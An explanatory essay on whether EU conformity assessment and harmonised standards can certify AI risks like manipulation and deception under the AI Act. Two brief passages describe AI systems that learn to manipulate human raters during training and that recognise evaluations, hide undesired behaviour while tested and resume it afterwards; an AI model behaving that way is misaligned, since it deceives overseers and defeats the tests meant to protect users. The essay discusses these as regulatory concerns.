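# Can EU conformity assessment certify AI risks that have no numerical threshold, such as manipulation and deception?

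## How a European standard creates a presumption of conformity

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale in the European Union. For many industrial goods, from kettles to lifts, the manufacturer carries it out alone or pays an independent body to take part, and then puts the CE marking on the product. The laws behind the marking set out what a product must achieve, for example that a kettle must protect its user from electric shock, and leave most of the technical detail to standards written by private organisations. A manufacturer who follows a recognised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the product meets the law unless they can show otherwise.

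The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, applies this model to systems that can harm fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Some of those harms, such as manipulation and deception, have no agreed unit or limit. Manipulation here means influence that changes what people do by impairing their ability to decide for themselves. The procedure was developed for products such as kettles and machines, but it relies less on numbers than those origins suggest. Whether it can certify anything about harms like manipulation depends partly on how it works.

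### The New Approach of 1985

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community removed technical barriers to trade more or less product by product. Member states had different safety rules for the same goods, and the Council of national ministers had to agree unanimously on directives full of technical specifications to replace them. Paul Channon, the British trade minister, called progress "disappointingly slow" in a written answer to Parliament in March 1985 (Hansard, 1985).

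Six weeks later the Council (1985) adopted its *Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach to technical harmonization and standards*. The Council wanted to stop the spread of overly technical directives and to settle the rules for a very large number of products with a single law. Under the New Approach, directives contain only essential requirements, which state in general terms the results a product must achieve. Standards organisations write the technical specifications. These are voluntary, but national authorities must accept that a product made to them meets the essential requirements. A producer who does not follow them must prove that the product meets those requirements.

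The Council required legislators to word the essential requirements precisely enough for certification bodies to apply them directly where no standard existed. It also listed criteria for choosing the first areas. It had to be "genuinely possible to distinguish" essential requirements from manufacturing specifications, and standardisers had to cover the area already or be able to. The products had to be similar enough to share requirements. There should normally also be reason to think that differing national rules impeded trade. The Council therefore put safety ahead of health, because little is left to delegate to standards where protecting the public requires many detailed specifications in the law itself. None of the criteria mentions measurement, so an area with no units of measurement could qualify if its requirements were clear enough to apply without a standard and standardisers had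 something definite to add.

### The 2008 framework and the 2012 regulation

Twenty-three years of separate directives produced definitions and procedures that did not quite match. To fix this, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) set out model clauses for later product laws. It is part of the New Legislative Framework. The Decision cannot bind future legislators. There is only a political commitment to use its clauses, and legislators may depart from them where a sector needs something else. Food, medicines, cosmetics and chemicals already had their own systems.

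The decision kept the division of labour from 1985. Product laws should set only essential requirements and express them as results. The wording must allow conformity to be assessed even where no harmonised standard exists or the manufacturer chooses not to use one. Where essential requirements are not possible or not appropriate, legislators may put detailed specifications in the law instead.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets out how the standards are made. It defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted at the Commission's request for the application of EU harmonisation law. Three organisations may adopt European standards: CEN for most products, CENELEC for electrical products, and ETSI for telecommunications.

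### The life of a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission, which specifies what the standard must contain and sets a deadline. The Commission first consults the standards organisations, stakeholder groups and sector experts, and a committee of member states examines the draft request. The standards organisation that receives the request has one month to accept or refuse it. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies may make that decision or vote on the finished standard. Legislators made this change mainly because of ETSI, where companies vote directly.

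A technical committee of experts drafts the standard, and many of them work for the companies that will use it. The regulation requires the standards organisations to encourage small firms, consumer groups, and environmental and social organisations to take part. The Commission does not write the text. According to its FAQ on the AI standards, its officials attend meetings of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes those standards, as observers and advisers who can point out quality problems early.

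When the committee has a full draft, the national standards bodies open it to public enquiry. Anyone can send comments through the body in their country, and the committee considers them and revises the text. Under the regulation, a standards body that receives comments on a draft from another standards body or the Commission must reply within three months and take due account of them. The national bodies then vote, and under CEN and CENELEC rules votes from larger countries count for more. If the draft gets enough votes, the organisation adopts it as a standard and the national bodies withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

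An adopted standard has no special legal effect yet. It also needs an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that shows which legal requirements each clause covers and which it does not. This annex sets the limits of the presumption of conformity. Following a clause that corresponds to no legal requirement creates no presumption. If the standard leaves a requirement uncovered, the manufacturer must meet it by other means.

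The Commission and the standards organisation then assess the standard against the Commission's original request. The Commission also reviews whether the content satisfies the law. It cannot apply new criteria at this stage, because the assessment must respect the relevant legislation and the request as issued, according to a European Parliament summary of the Commission's guidance. If the law changes in the meantime, the Commission should amend the request. If the standard passes, the Commission must publish its reference in the EU's Official Journal "without delay". The standard creates a presumption of conformity once its reference is published.

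The Commission can cite a standard in part, and it can reverse a citation. A member state or the European Parliament may lodge a formal objection if it considers that a standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then consults experts and decides whether to publish the reference, publish it with a restriction or refuse to publish it. If the reference is already in the Official Journal, the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw it. A restriction typically removes particular clauses from the presumption of conformity. If the Commission withdraws the reference, companies may still use the standard, because it is voluntary, but doing so no longer gives them the presumption. The Commission posts its decisions on objections on its public *Notification system* page.

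### What the presumption changes

If a kettle's manufacturer has followed a cited standard on the safety of household appliances, an inspector who doubts the kettle cannot simply ask for proof that it is safe. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the authority, which must show that the kettle does not comply with the law. Without a standard, the manufacturer carries that burden and must explain in the technical documentation why its own solution achieves the required result.

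The inspector can rebut the presumption in two ways. The first is to show that the kettle does not follow the standard, so the presumption never applied. The Council anticipated this case in 1985 and treated a manufacturer's refusal to hand over its test data as sufficient reason for doubt. The second is to show that the kettle follows the standard but still fails the essential requirement, which points to a fault in the standard. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2008 decision, an authority that restricts a product without the manufacturer's agreement must tell the Commission which of the two it has found. If the standard is faulty, it goes back to the Commission and the standards organisation.

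The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a guidance page from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warns that a standard may not cover everything necessary, even if it is cited in the Official Journal. A product can also comply with the law in full and still present a risk to health, safety or another public interest. The 2008 decision has a separate procedure for such products, under which the member state must have the manufacturer remove the risk, or have the product withdrawn or recalled.

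The presumption arises automatically by law when a product conforms to a cited standard, so nobody issues or signs it. The manufacturer signs the declaration of conformity and remains responsible for the product throughout. The presumption is therefore different from a certificate, which an outside body issues after an examination. Whether the law requires a certificate depends on the assessment route.

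### Who does the checking

The 2008 decision sets out assessment procedures, called modules, which legislators choose according to the type of product and the seriousness of the risk. The modules range from assessment by the manufacturer alone to an audit of the whole operation, from design to final testing, by a notified body. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The table lists the main modules, and a product law may offer one or several of them.

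| Route | The manufacturer's part | The outside body's part |
|---|---|---|
| Module A: internal control | Analyses the risks, documents the design, tests the product and declares conformity | None |
| Module A2: internal control with random checks | The same | Tests samples of finished products at random intervals |
| Modules B and C: type examination | Submits the design, then keeps production true to the approved type | Examines the design, and usually a specimen, and issues a certificate |
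| Modules B and D: type examination with production quality assurance | Submits the design and runs an approved quality system for production | Examines the design and audits the production system |
| Module H: full quality assurance | Runs an approved quality system for design, production and testing | Approves and audits the system; may visit without notice and test products |
| Module H1: full quality assurance with design examination | The same, and submits the design | The same, and issues a certificate for the design |

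In a type examination, if the manufacturer has used the solutions in a harmonised standard, the notified body checks whether they were applied correctly. If the manufacturer has used other solutions, the notified body has to judge whether the result meets the essential requirements, which is harder, and may be very hard for a new kind of product.

In modules D and H, the notified body must also presume that a quality system meets the legal requirements for such systems, to the extent that its elements comply with the relevant harmonised standard. The approval covers the manufacturer's organisation, including its responsibilities, design controls, test plans and records. Auditors judge whether this system is fit to ensure that products comply. They review technical documentation, must have experience of the product technology, and may test products on unannounced visits, but the approval does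 not depend on the notified body measuring the property that the law is ultimately about.

The AI Act uses variants of both internal control and quality-system assessment, and a provider can complete either without an outsider measuring the system's behaviour numerically. How much the approval means depends on what the standard requires the provider to do.

### When no suitable standard exists

A European standard takes six years on average to produce, and the Commission wants to cut that to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Several product laws, including the AI Act, let the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that does not satisfy the law. Following these specifications gives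 a similar presumption of conformity, and the power to adopt them gives the Commission some leverage over the standards organisations. Common specifications do not make it easier to set a limit for manipulation, because Commission officials, like the engineers on a standards committee, have no unit in which to express one.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one, with firmer deadlines and clearer conditions for common specifications. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis for the open-technology think tank OpenForum Europe, traces the revision to uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, the arrival of common specifications and the system's poor fit with fast-moving technologies, especially software. The regulation was still a proposal in early December, when SBS, SMEunited and EBC, three associations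 of small businesses, asked for a stronger voice in it (*Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). The 2008 framework is being revised as part of the same package, according to CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act*. For now the 2008 and 2012 texts apply.

### Four ways to express a requirement

The European Parliament and Council's 2012 regulation does not prescribe the form a requirement must take. A technical specification may set levels of quality or performance, test methods, or production processes where these affect the product's characteristics. In practice, the requirements in European standards take four forms, which differ widely in what a checker can establish.

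A numerical limit is the most familiar kind of requirement. The European standard for children's cots, EN 716, caps the gap between the bars at 65 millimetres so that a baby cannot slip through. The limit is useful only with a test method. Here, the tester pushes a gauge of fixed shape between the bars with a set force. Two laboratories should then reach the same result, and a cot with 55-millimetre gaps passes by a wider margin than one with 64-millimetre gaps. The committee that wrote the standard decided that 65 was the right number, and the laboratory does not revisit that decision.

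Other requirements are checked with a pass-or-fail test that has no scale. For example, a tester probes a kettle's openings with a jointed metal finger of exact dimensions, and the kettle fails if the finger can touch a live part. The test cannot rank two kettles that both pass. Its usefulness depends on how well the metal finger represents real fingers, including children's. Such a test doesn't need a unit for measuring the hazard, but it must closely imitate the situation in which the harm occurs.

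Standards usually prescribe a process when nobody can inspect the finished product for the property that matters. A laboratory cannot test a wound dressing for sterility without opening the packet and spoiling it. EN ISO 11135, the standard for sterilisation with ethylene oxide gas, therefore sets out how the manufacturer must develop, validate and monitor the process, and which records to keep. The chance that a microbe survives must still meet a numerical limit, commonly one in a million, but manufacturers infer it from the process rather than measure it on the dressings. They can do this because microbiologists know how gas concentration, temperature, humidity and time affect the survival of microbes. Without such knowledge, records can show that the manufacturer followed the process, but not that the product has the required property.

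Finally, a standard can require a documented expert judgement. For example, no single test settles whether a new contact lens material is harmless to the eye. EN ISO 10993-1, on the biological evaluation of medical devices, requires knowledgeable and experienced professionals to plan, carry out and document the evaluation. They consider the material, the length of contact and the existing data, decide which tests are needed, and give reasons for their conclusion. An auditor can check their qualifications, look for gaps in the file and question the reasoning. Another expert might still weigh the same evidence differently, and no measurement would settle the disagreement.

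Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard, compliance with any of the four forms gives the same presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers. But the forms differ in how hard the presumption is to rebut. An authority can measure the cot again or repeat the finger test in an afternoon. If the presumption rests on a well-kept process record, the authority has to show that the process does not deliver the result. If it rests on a documented judgement, the authority has to persuade the Commission, and perhaps a court, that the expert was wrong.

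## Where the AI Act deals with manipulation and deception

Four parts of the AI Act apply to manipulation and deception, but only one involves conformity assessment. Article 5 bans the most harmful forms. Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for high-risk AI systems, which must undergo conformity assessment. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. Article 55 requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

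The Act divides these duties mainly between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but left the ban on manipulation unchanged.

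### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided. The result must also be significant harm to someone, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

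The Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques meant to change behaviour, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers effects that nobody intended.

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain them, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, a subliminal technique influences people without their noticing, for example through images shown too briefly to register. A purposefully manipulative technique is meant to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy,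 typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do.

The ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can cover a system even if no one intended it to manipulate people. The system may have learned to do so from examples in its training data, or because manipulating the people who rated its answers earned it better scores in training. Merely incidental manipulation falls outside the ban, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors may also fall outside it, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health and elections.

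One of the European Commission's examples of deception is a system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, stops its undesired behaviour during the evaluation and resumes it afterwards. Such a system could pass the tests that a certificate would be based on.

The Commission draws on the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices to interpret the distortion of behaviour. An authority has to prove only that the technique was likely to change behaviour, not that it did. The usual benchmark is the average member of the group that the system affects. In consumer law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The test is expressly not statistical, so nobody has to show that a certain percentage of consumers would have given way. Courts and authorities judge for themselves what the typical reaction would be, and may use behavioural research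 to help them. If a system tailors its messages so closely that the average person is not a useful benchmark, the authority may look at the effect on particular individuals.

To make an informed decision, people must understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. The impairment must be substantial and go beyond lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. The European Commission gives the example of emotion analysis. A company persuades customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but manipulates them if it does so secretly to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Measuring how strongly each use affected sales would not distinguish them, because they differ in secrecy and in whose interests the system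 serves.

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission considers its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The Commission assigns no weights to these factors and acknowledges that psychological harm is harder to measure. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking does not count as significantly harmful, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent may well count as significantly harmful if it is likely to lead to serious consequences such as suicidal behaviour. The authority also asks whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

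Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them easier to exploit. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require an appreciably impaired ability to decide, since these people may already be less able to protect themselves. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that praises children for completing increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Loneliness does not count as a social situation under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone may experience it. To be prohibited, a system that exploits lonely adults must therefore meet the stricter conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

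The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the two bans set a high threshold with some highly subjective elements. It treats the causal link between technique, behaviour and harm as a separate condition. An authority applying these conditions relies more on judgement, like an expert evaluating a contact lens material, than on measurement, like a tester pushing a gauge between the bars of a cot.

### Enforcement of the ban

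A provider must ensure that its system complies with Article 5 before launch, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, act on their own initiative or after a complaint. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret Article 5's bans narrowly.

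The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole responsibility for supervising many of the most widely used systems. These include systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. They also include systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as regulated products. A complaint that a leading chatbot manipulates its users would therefore usually go to the AI Office.

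No harmonised standard can give a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 5. Under Article 40, the presumption covers only the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of Chapter III and the duties of model providers in Chapter V, while Article 5's bans are in Chapter II. Standards may still have some value as evidence, since the Commission's recommended precautions include following industry standards for safe and ethical AI, but the authority can weigh that evidence freely.

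The bans that legislators added in 2026 are easier to test than the ban on manipulation. The provider of a system that was not built to produce the forbidden images breaks the law only if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. According to the recitals of the European Union's 2026 regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Legislators set no numerical limit here either, but inspectors can enter prompts and see whether the system produces the images. Manipulation is harder to test because it results in a decision that a person would not otherwise have made, and an inspector cannot see what that person would have done without the system.

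### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its intended use appears in Annex III. Most entries in Annex III concern decisions about people, such as hiring, grading and credit scoring. Only point 8(b) is about influencing people's own decisions. It covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote.

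The exception covers systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools that organise or optimise a campaign's administration or logistics. A chatbot that a party offers to undecided voters to win them over is therefore high-risk, while software that plans canvassers' routes is not. A tool that drafts messages for campaign staff to edit and send is harder to classify.

The word "intended" limits the category considerably. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A general chatbot that sways voters is not high-risk under point 8(b) if its provider does not offer it for that purpose. Companion apps and shopping assistants are not usually high-risk either, although the European Commission's examples of harmful manipulation include companion apps. The Commission observes that in most cases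 providers do not offer systems for a manipulative purpose. The Act therefore leaves much of the manipulation that worries the Commission outside conformity assessment.

A campaign that turns a general chatbot into a tool for persuading voters changes the chatbot's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so it must carry out the conformity assessment itself. Under the 2026 amendment, the company that made the chatbot must supply documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The company is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the campaign would have to assess a system it did not build and may not be able to inspect closely.

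Manipulation can also come up in the assessment of other high-risk systems. Annex III includes systems that recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and a company could use one to target customers when they are most vulnerable. A mental-health chatbot may count as a medical device. The provider of either system must address the risks to fundamental rights, and in some cases an outside body checks its work.

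### What a high-risk provider must show

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of the product. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Manipulation counts as a risk to fundamental rights because it can infringe human dignity, which the European Commission understands to include individual autonomy. Article 9 therefore covers manipulation without listing it as a separate risk.

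The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The provider of a chatbot that canvasses voters would have to estimate how many people might make a different choice because of it, and how serious that is for them and for the election. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information.

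The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and overall. The Act does not define "acceptable" or set criteria for it. It also does not specify who makes the judgement, but under internal control it can only be the provider.

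Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The provider of the voter chatbot might, for instance, decide in advance that no more than 1 per cent of replies in a set of test conversations may contain a false claim about a candidate. That would be a full quantitative threshold, with a number and a method, but the provider would have chosen both. The threshold would also miss manipulation through true statements. In a consumer case that the Commission cites, the EU's Court of Justice held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

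Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents the provider from choosing a limit to fit the results. It does not ensure that the metric measures manipulation or that the limit is strict enough.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. These metrics may be poor measures of manipulation, because a system that accurately predicts which message will sway a voter could be better at manipulating that voter. Under Article 15, the Commission must also work with bodies such as metrology authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". That wording is broad enough to include a benchmark for deceptiveness, but the Act does not require one or set a deadline.

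### Who carries out the assessment

The provider of the voter chatbot carries out the conformity assessment itself. Article 43 prescribes internal control for every system in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, whether or not a harmonised standard exists. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. The new Annex XIV lists the kinds of system for which authorities can designate notified bodies, and the only Annex III systems it includes are the biometric ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the amending regulation, contains the full annex. The Commission could extend third-party assessment to election systems through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

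The provider of a biometric system, including one that recognises emotions, may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system or, in areas such as policing and migration, a market surveillance authority acting as one. By contrast, the provider of a system for persuading voters assesses its own system even when no such standards or specifications exist.

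AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer with a high-risk AI system may do this only if the standards or common specifications it applied also cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. A gap in a standard's Annex ZA could therefore force the manufacturer to use a notified body. The Omnibus removed machinery from this arrangement, and the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation.

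The presumption of conformity is available for all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, including Article 9. If the Commission cited a standard that dealt adequately with risks to fundamental rights, the provider of a voter chatbot could rely on it. Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications if the available standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission expects compliance with the high-risk requirements to help keep a system lawful. However, the presumption does not cover Article 5, so a chatbot with a CE marking could still manipulate people in a prohibited way.

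### Disclosure and general-purpose models

Article 50 covers a narrower kind of deception, about whether people are dealing with a human or a machine. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

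An inspector can check whether a label is present much more easily than whether a chatbot has impaired someone's judgement. But the European Commission notes that labelled chatbots and deepfakes may still distort people's behaviour, and Article 5 may then apply. The presumption of conformity in Article 40 does not cover Article 50. Providers and deployers can instead follow codes of practice on marking and labelling, and the Commission assesses whether following them is adequate. If it finds a code inadequate, it may adopt common rules.

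Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is numerical, but it measures the amount of computation used in training rather than whether the model deceives anyone.

The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. A harmonised standard could create a presumption of conformity with Article 55, even though models do not undergo conformity assessment or carry a CE marking. The AI Office supervises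 their providers directly.

### The dates now in force

The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems that were already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and the bans added by the Omnibus took effect that day.

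The high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU's 2026 regulation cites the late arrival of standards as one reason for the change. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that legislators mostly gave themselves more time and left the problems with the high-risk rules in place.

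The requirements for systems that influence voting apply from December 2027, after the French presidential election due that spring. A system already on the market by then will need to comply only if its design later changes significantly, or by August 2030 if it is intended for public authorities. A voter chatbot launched in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned might therefore never undergo conformity assessment, though Article 5 would apply to it from launch.

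| Provision | Property reached | Who checks | Presumption available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulation and deception that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | National authorities or the AI Office, without prior approval | No |
| Article 5(1)(b) | Harmful exploitation of age, disability, or social or economic situation | National authorities or the AI Office, without prior approval | No |
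| Articles 9 and 15, for systems intended to influence voting | Risks to fundamental rights, which can include manipulation; accuracy | The provider, through internal control | Yes, as far as a cited standard or common specification covers the requirement |
| Articles 9 and 15, for emotion recognition | The same | The provider if it has fully applied standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body or an authority acting as one | Yes, to the same extent |
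| Articles 9 and 15, for AI in regulated products | The same, in products such as medical devices | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on the product's own law | Yes, to the same extent |
| Article 50 | Deception about whether a person is dealing with AI or seeing its output | National authorities or the AI Office, without prior approval | No; codes of practice instead |
| Article 55 | Systemic risks, which can include large-scale manipulation | The AI Office, with no conformity assessment | Yes, as far as a cited standard or common specification covers the duty |

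## Four answers to whether such properties can be certified

Engineers, lawyers and campaigners have disagreed since the Commission's 2021 proposal about whether any standard could justify presuming that a voter chatbot's remaining risk of manipulation is acceptable. Some of the criticism predates the final text, but the Act still uses the disputed words, requiring an "acceptable" residual risk and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Most of the critics and defenders write about fundamental rights, fairness or accuracy in general, so applying their arguments to a chatbot that sways voters takes a further step.

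### Process standards are enough

Nobody can yet quantify the risk that a chatbot will manipulate a voter, but a standard can still require the provider to look for that risk, reduce it, test what remains and record the results. An assessor can then determine whether the provider did this work competently.

The Commission, CEN and CENELEC have in practice committed themselves to a version of this view. In May 2023 the two standards bodies accepted the Commission's request for standards on the high-risk requirements. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), the Commission asked for concrete, verifiable specifications, including procedures for verification, validation and testing. Because no standard can cover every use of AI, each should at least offer a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them, so that providers can choose the ones that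 suit their systems. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, expects the standards to rely mainly on a small number of general requirements, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) defend this approach in detail in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. They begin by arguing that, without standards, a legal duty to manage risk would remain a general principle until someone broke it down into tasks, documents and checks. Each provider would devise its own proof of compliance, and assessors could not compare one provider's evidence with another's.

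Under this scheme, the provider of a voter chatbot would first declare the chatbot's purpose, its operating conditions and the misuse it can foresee. It would then list the hazards, such as the chatbot exploiting a voter's fear of crime, and match each hazard to a control and each control to a test. Testers who do not answer to the developers would try to provoke the behaviour. After launch, the provider would monitor the chatbot and follow a rule, set in advance, about which changes require a new evaluation. The results would go into an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about the system to evidence and states the residual risk, so that an assessor who doubts the conclusion can find which claim lacks adequate evidence.

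One technical objection is that a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so two laboratories might never reproduce each other's results. Bisconti and Galisai answer that reproducibility should mean stable measurements rather than identical outputs. If a provider reports that 3 per cent of replies in a set of test conversations put improper pressure on the voter, another laboratory should get a figure within the stated margin of error, even if no two replies match word for word. Laboratories would report how much their results vary between runs and between computers.

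They do not expect a single figure to capture manipulation. They write that a system's potential to manipulate depends on the context and that testers need scenarios to explore it. They concede that it is "inherently difficult" to define a family of such tests precisely enough for independent laboratories to reach similar results. They do not claim that these procedures solve AI safety. The procedures let assessors compare systems, notice when a new version is worse than the last, and hold providers to their claims.

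Bisconti and Galisai do not say that process is always enough. They want general standards to leave thresholds out, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Supplementary standards for particular uses, which they call profiles, would set the thresholds. A profile for clinical software might set the minimum share of sick patients that the software must detect. Its writers could draw on the established practice of assessing health technologies, but there is no comparable practice for political persuasion.

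When nobody knows the right threshold, the two authors would have providers release a system in stages, with safeguards and close monitoring. This is a reasonable precaution for software that stays in use for years, but it offers less protection in an election campaign, which may be over before the monitoring reveals a problem.

### A standard needs metrics and thresholds

A provider can complete every step of a process and still choose a test it was bound to pass. Tamponi and colleagues argue this about robustness, a system's ability to keep performing well when its inputs change. Article 15 requires robustness without specifying which changes the system must withstand or how much its performance may drop.

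To show how much this leaves open, they compare two studies of similar neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers tested a system for kidney cancer against six kinds of deliberate attack on the images, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a system for tuberculosis on chest X-rays from China and tested whether it still worked on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how well their system distinguished between images with and without signs of disease, before and after the change in images. A system could pass either test and fail the other. If a standard asks only for robustness testing, the provider decides which test to use.

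Tamponi and colleagues fear that general standards will lead to "superficial compliance". They point out that the checklist for assessing harmonised standards requires the mandatory parts to leave no room for arbitrary choices. They think the Joint Research Centre's hope for requirements that are both general and precise is hardly feasible. They also doubt that the current and planned robustness standards will satisfy the Commission's own request.

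Accuracy can also be hard to pin down, though it sounds easier than robustness. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with an app whose makers claimed 99.8 per cent accuracy in detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If 2 in every 1,000 moles are malignant, a program that calls every mole harmless will be right 998 times out of 1,000, which is also 99.8 per cent, but its recall, the share of cancers it finds, will be zero.

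Before calling a system accurate enough, the provider must choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. Each choice involves a value judgement. The ordinary accuracy score, for example, gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary referral. An average can hide poor results for a small group of patients, and a test set with too few of those patients may not reveal the problem.

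The provider of a voter chatbot would face the same four choices. It could count false statements and ignore pressure on voters. It could combine a poor score for pressure with a good one for politeness. It could test only short conversations with well-informed adults, although the chatbot will also have long ones with confused first-time voters. It could take its threshold from a competitor's chatbot that is no better than its own. The Act requires providers to document and justify their accuracy metrics, so the provider's file would contain a reason for each decision. Without a prescribed test or limit, an assessor would have little basis for rejecting those reasons.

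Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), which includes interviews with JTC 21 experts, explains that committees tend not to supply such limits because standards bodies keep standards general to avoid hard value choices. The main AI standard therefore risks repeating the ethical principles and legal requirements it was supposed to make precise. Gornet proposes standards for specific uses, where the technology and context are known.

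Tamponi and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the profiles that Bisconti and Galisai want. General standards would set out shared principles and terms, and more specific ones would list the relevant risks in each field and guide the choice of tests and thresholds. Because a fixed test can become obsolete within months, the standards bodies would maintain a repository of recommended methods, to which providers could propose additions. The main difference is that Tamponi and colleagues see the specific standards as more urgent. They think general standards alone may be "operationally meaningless", while Bisconti and Galisai think these already give assessors something useful to check.

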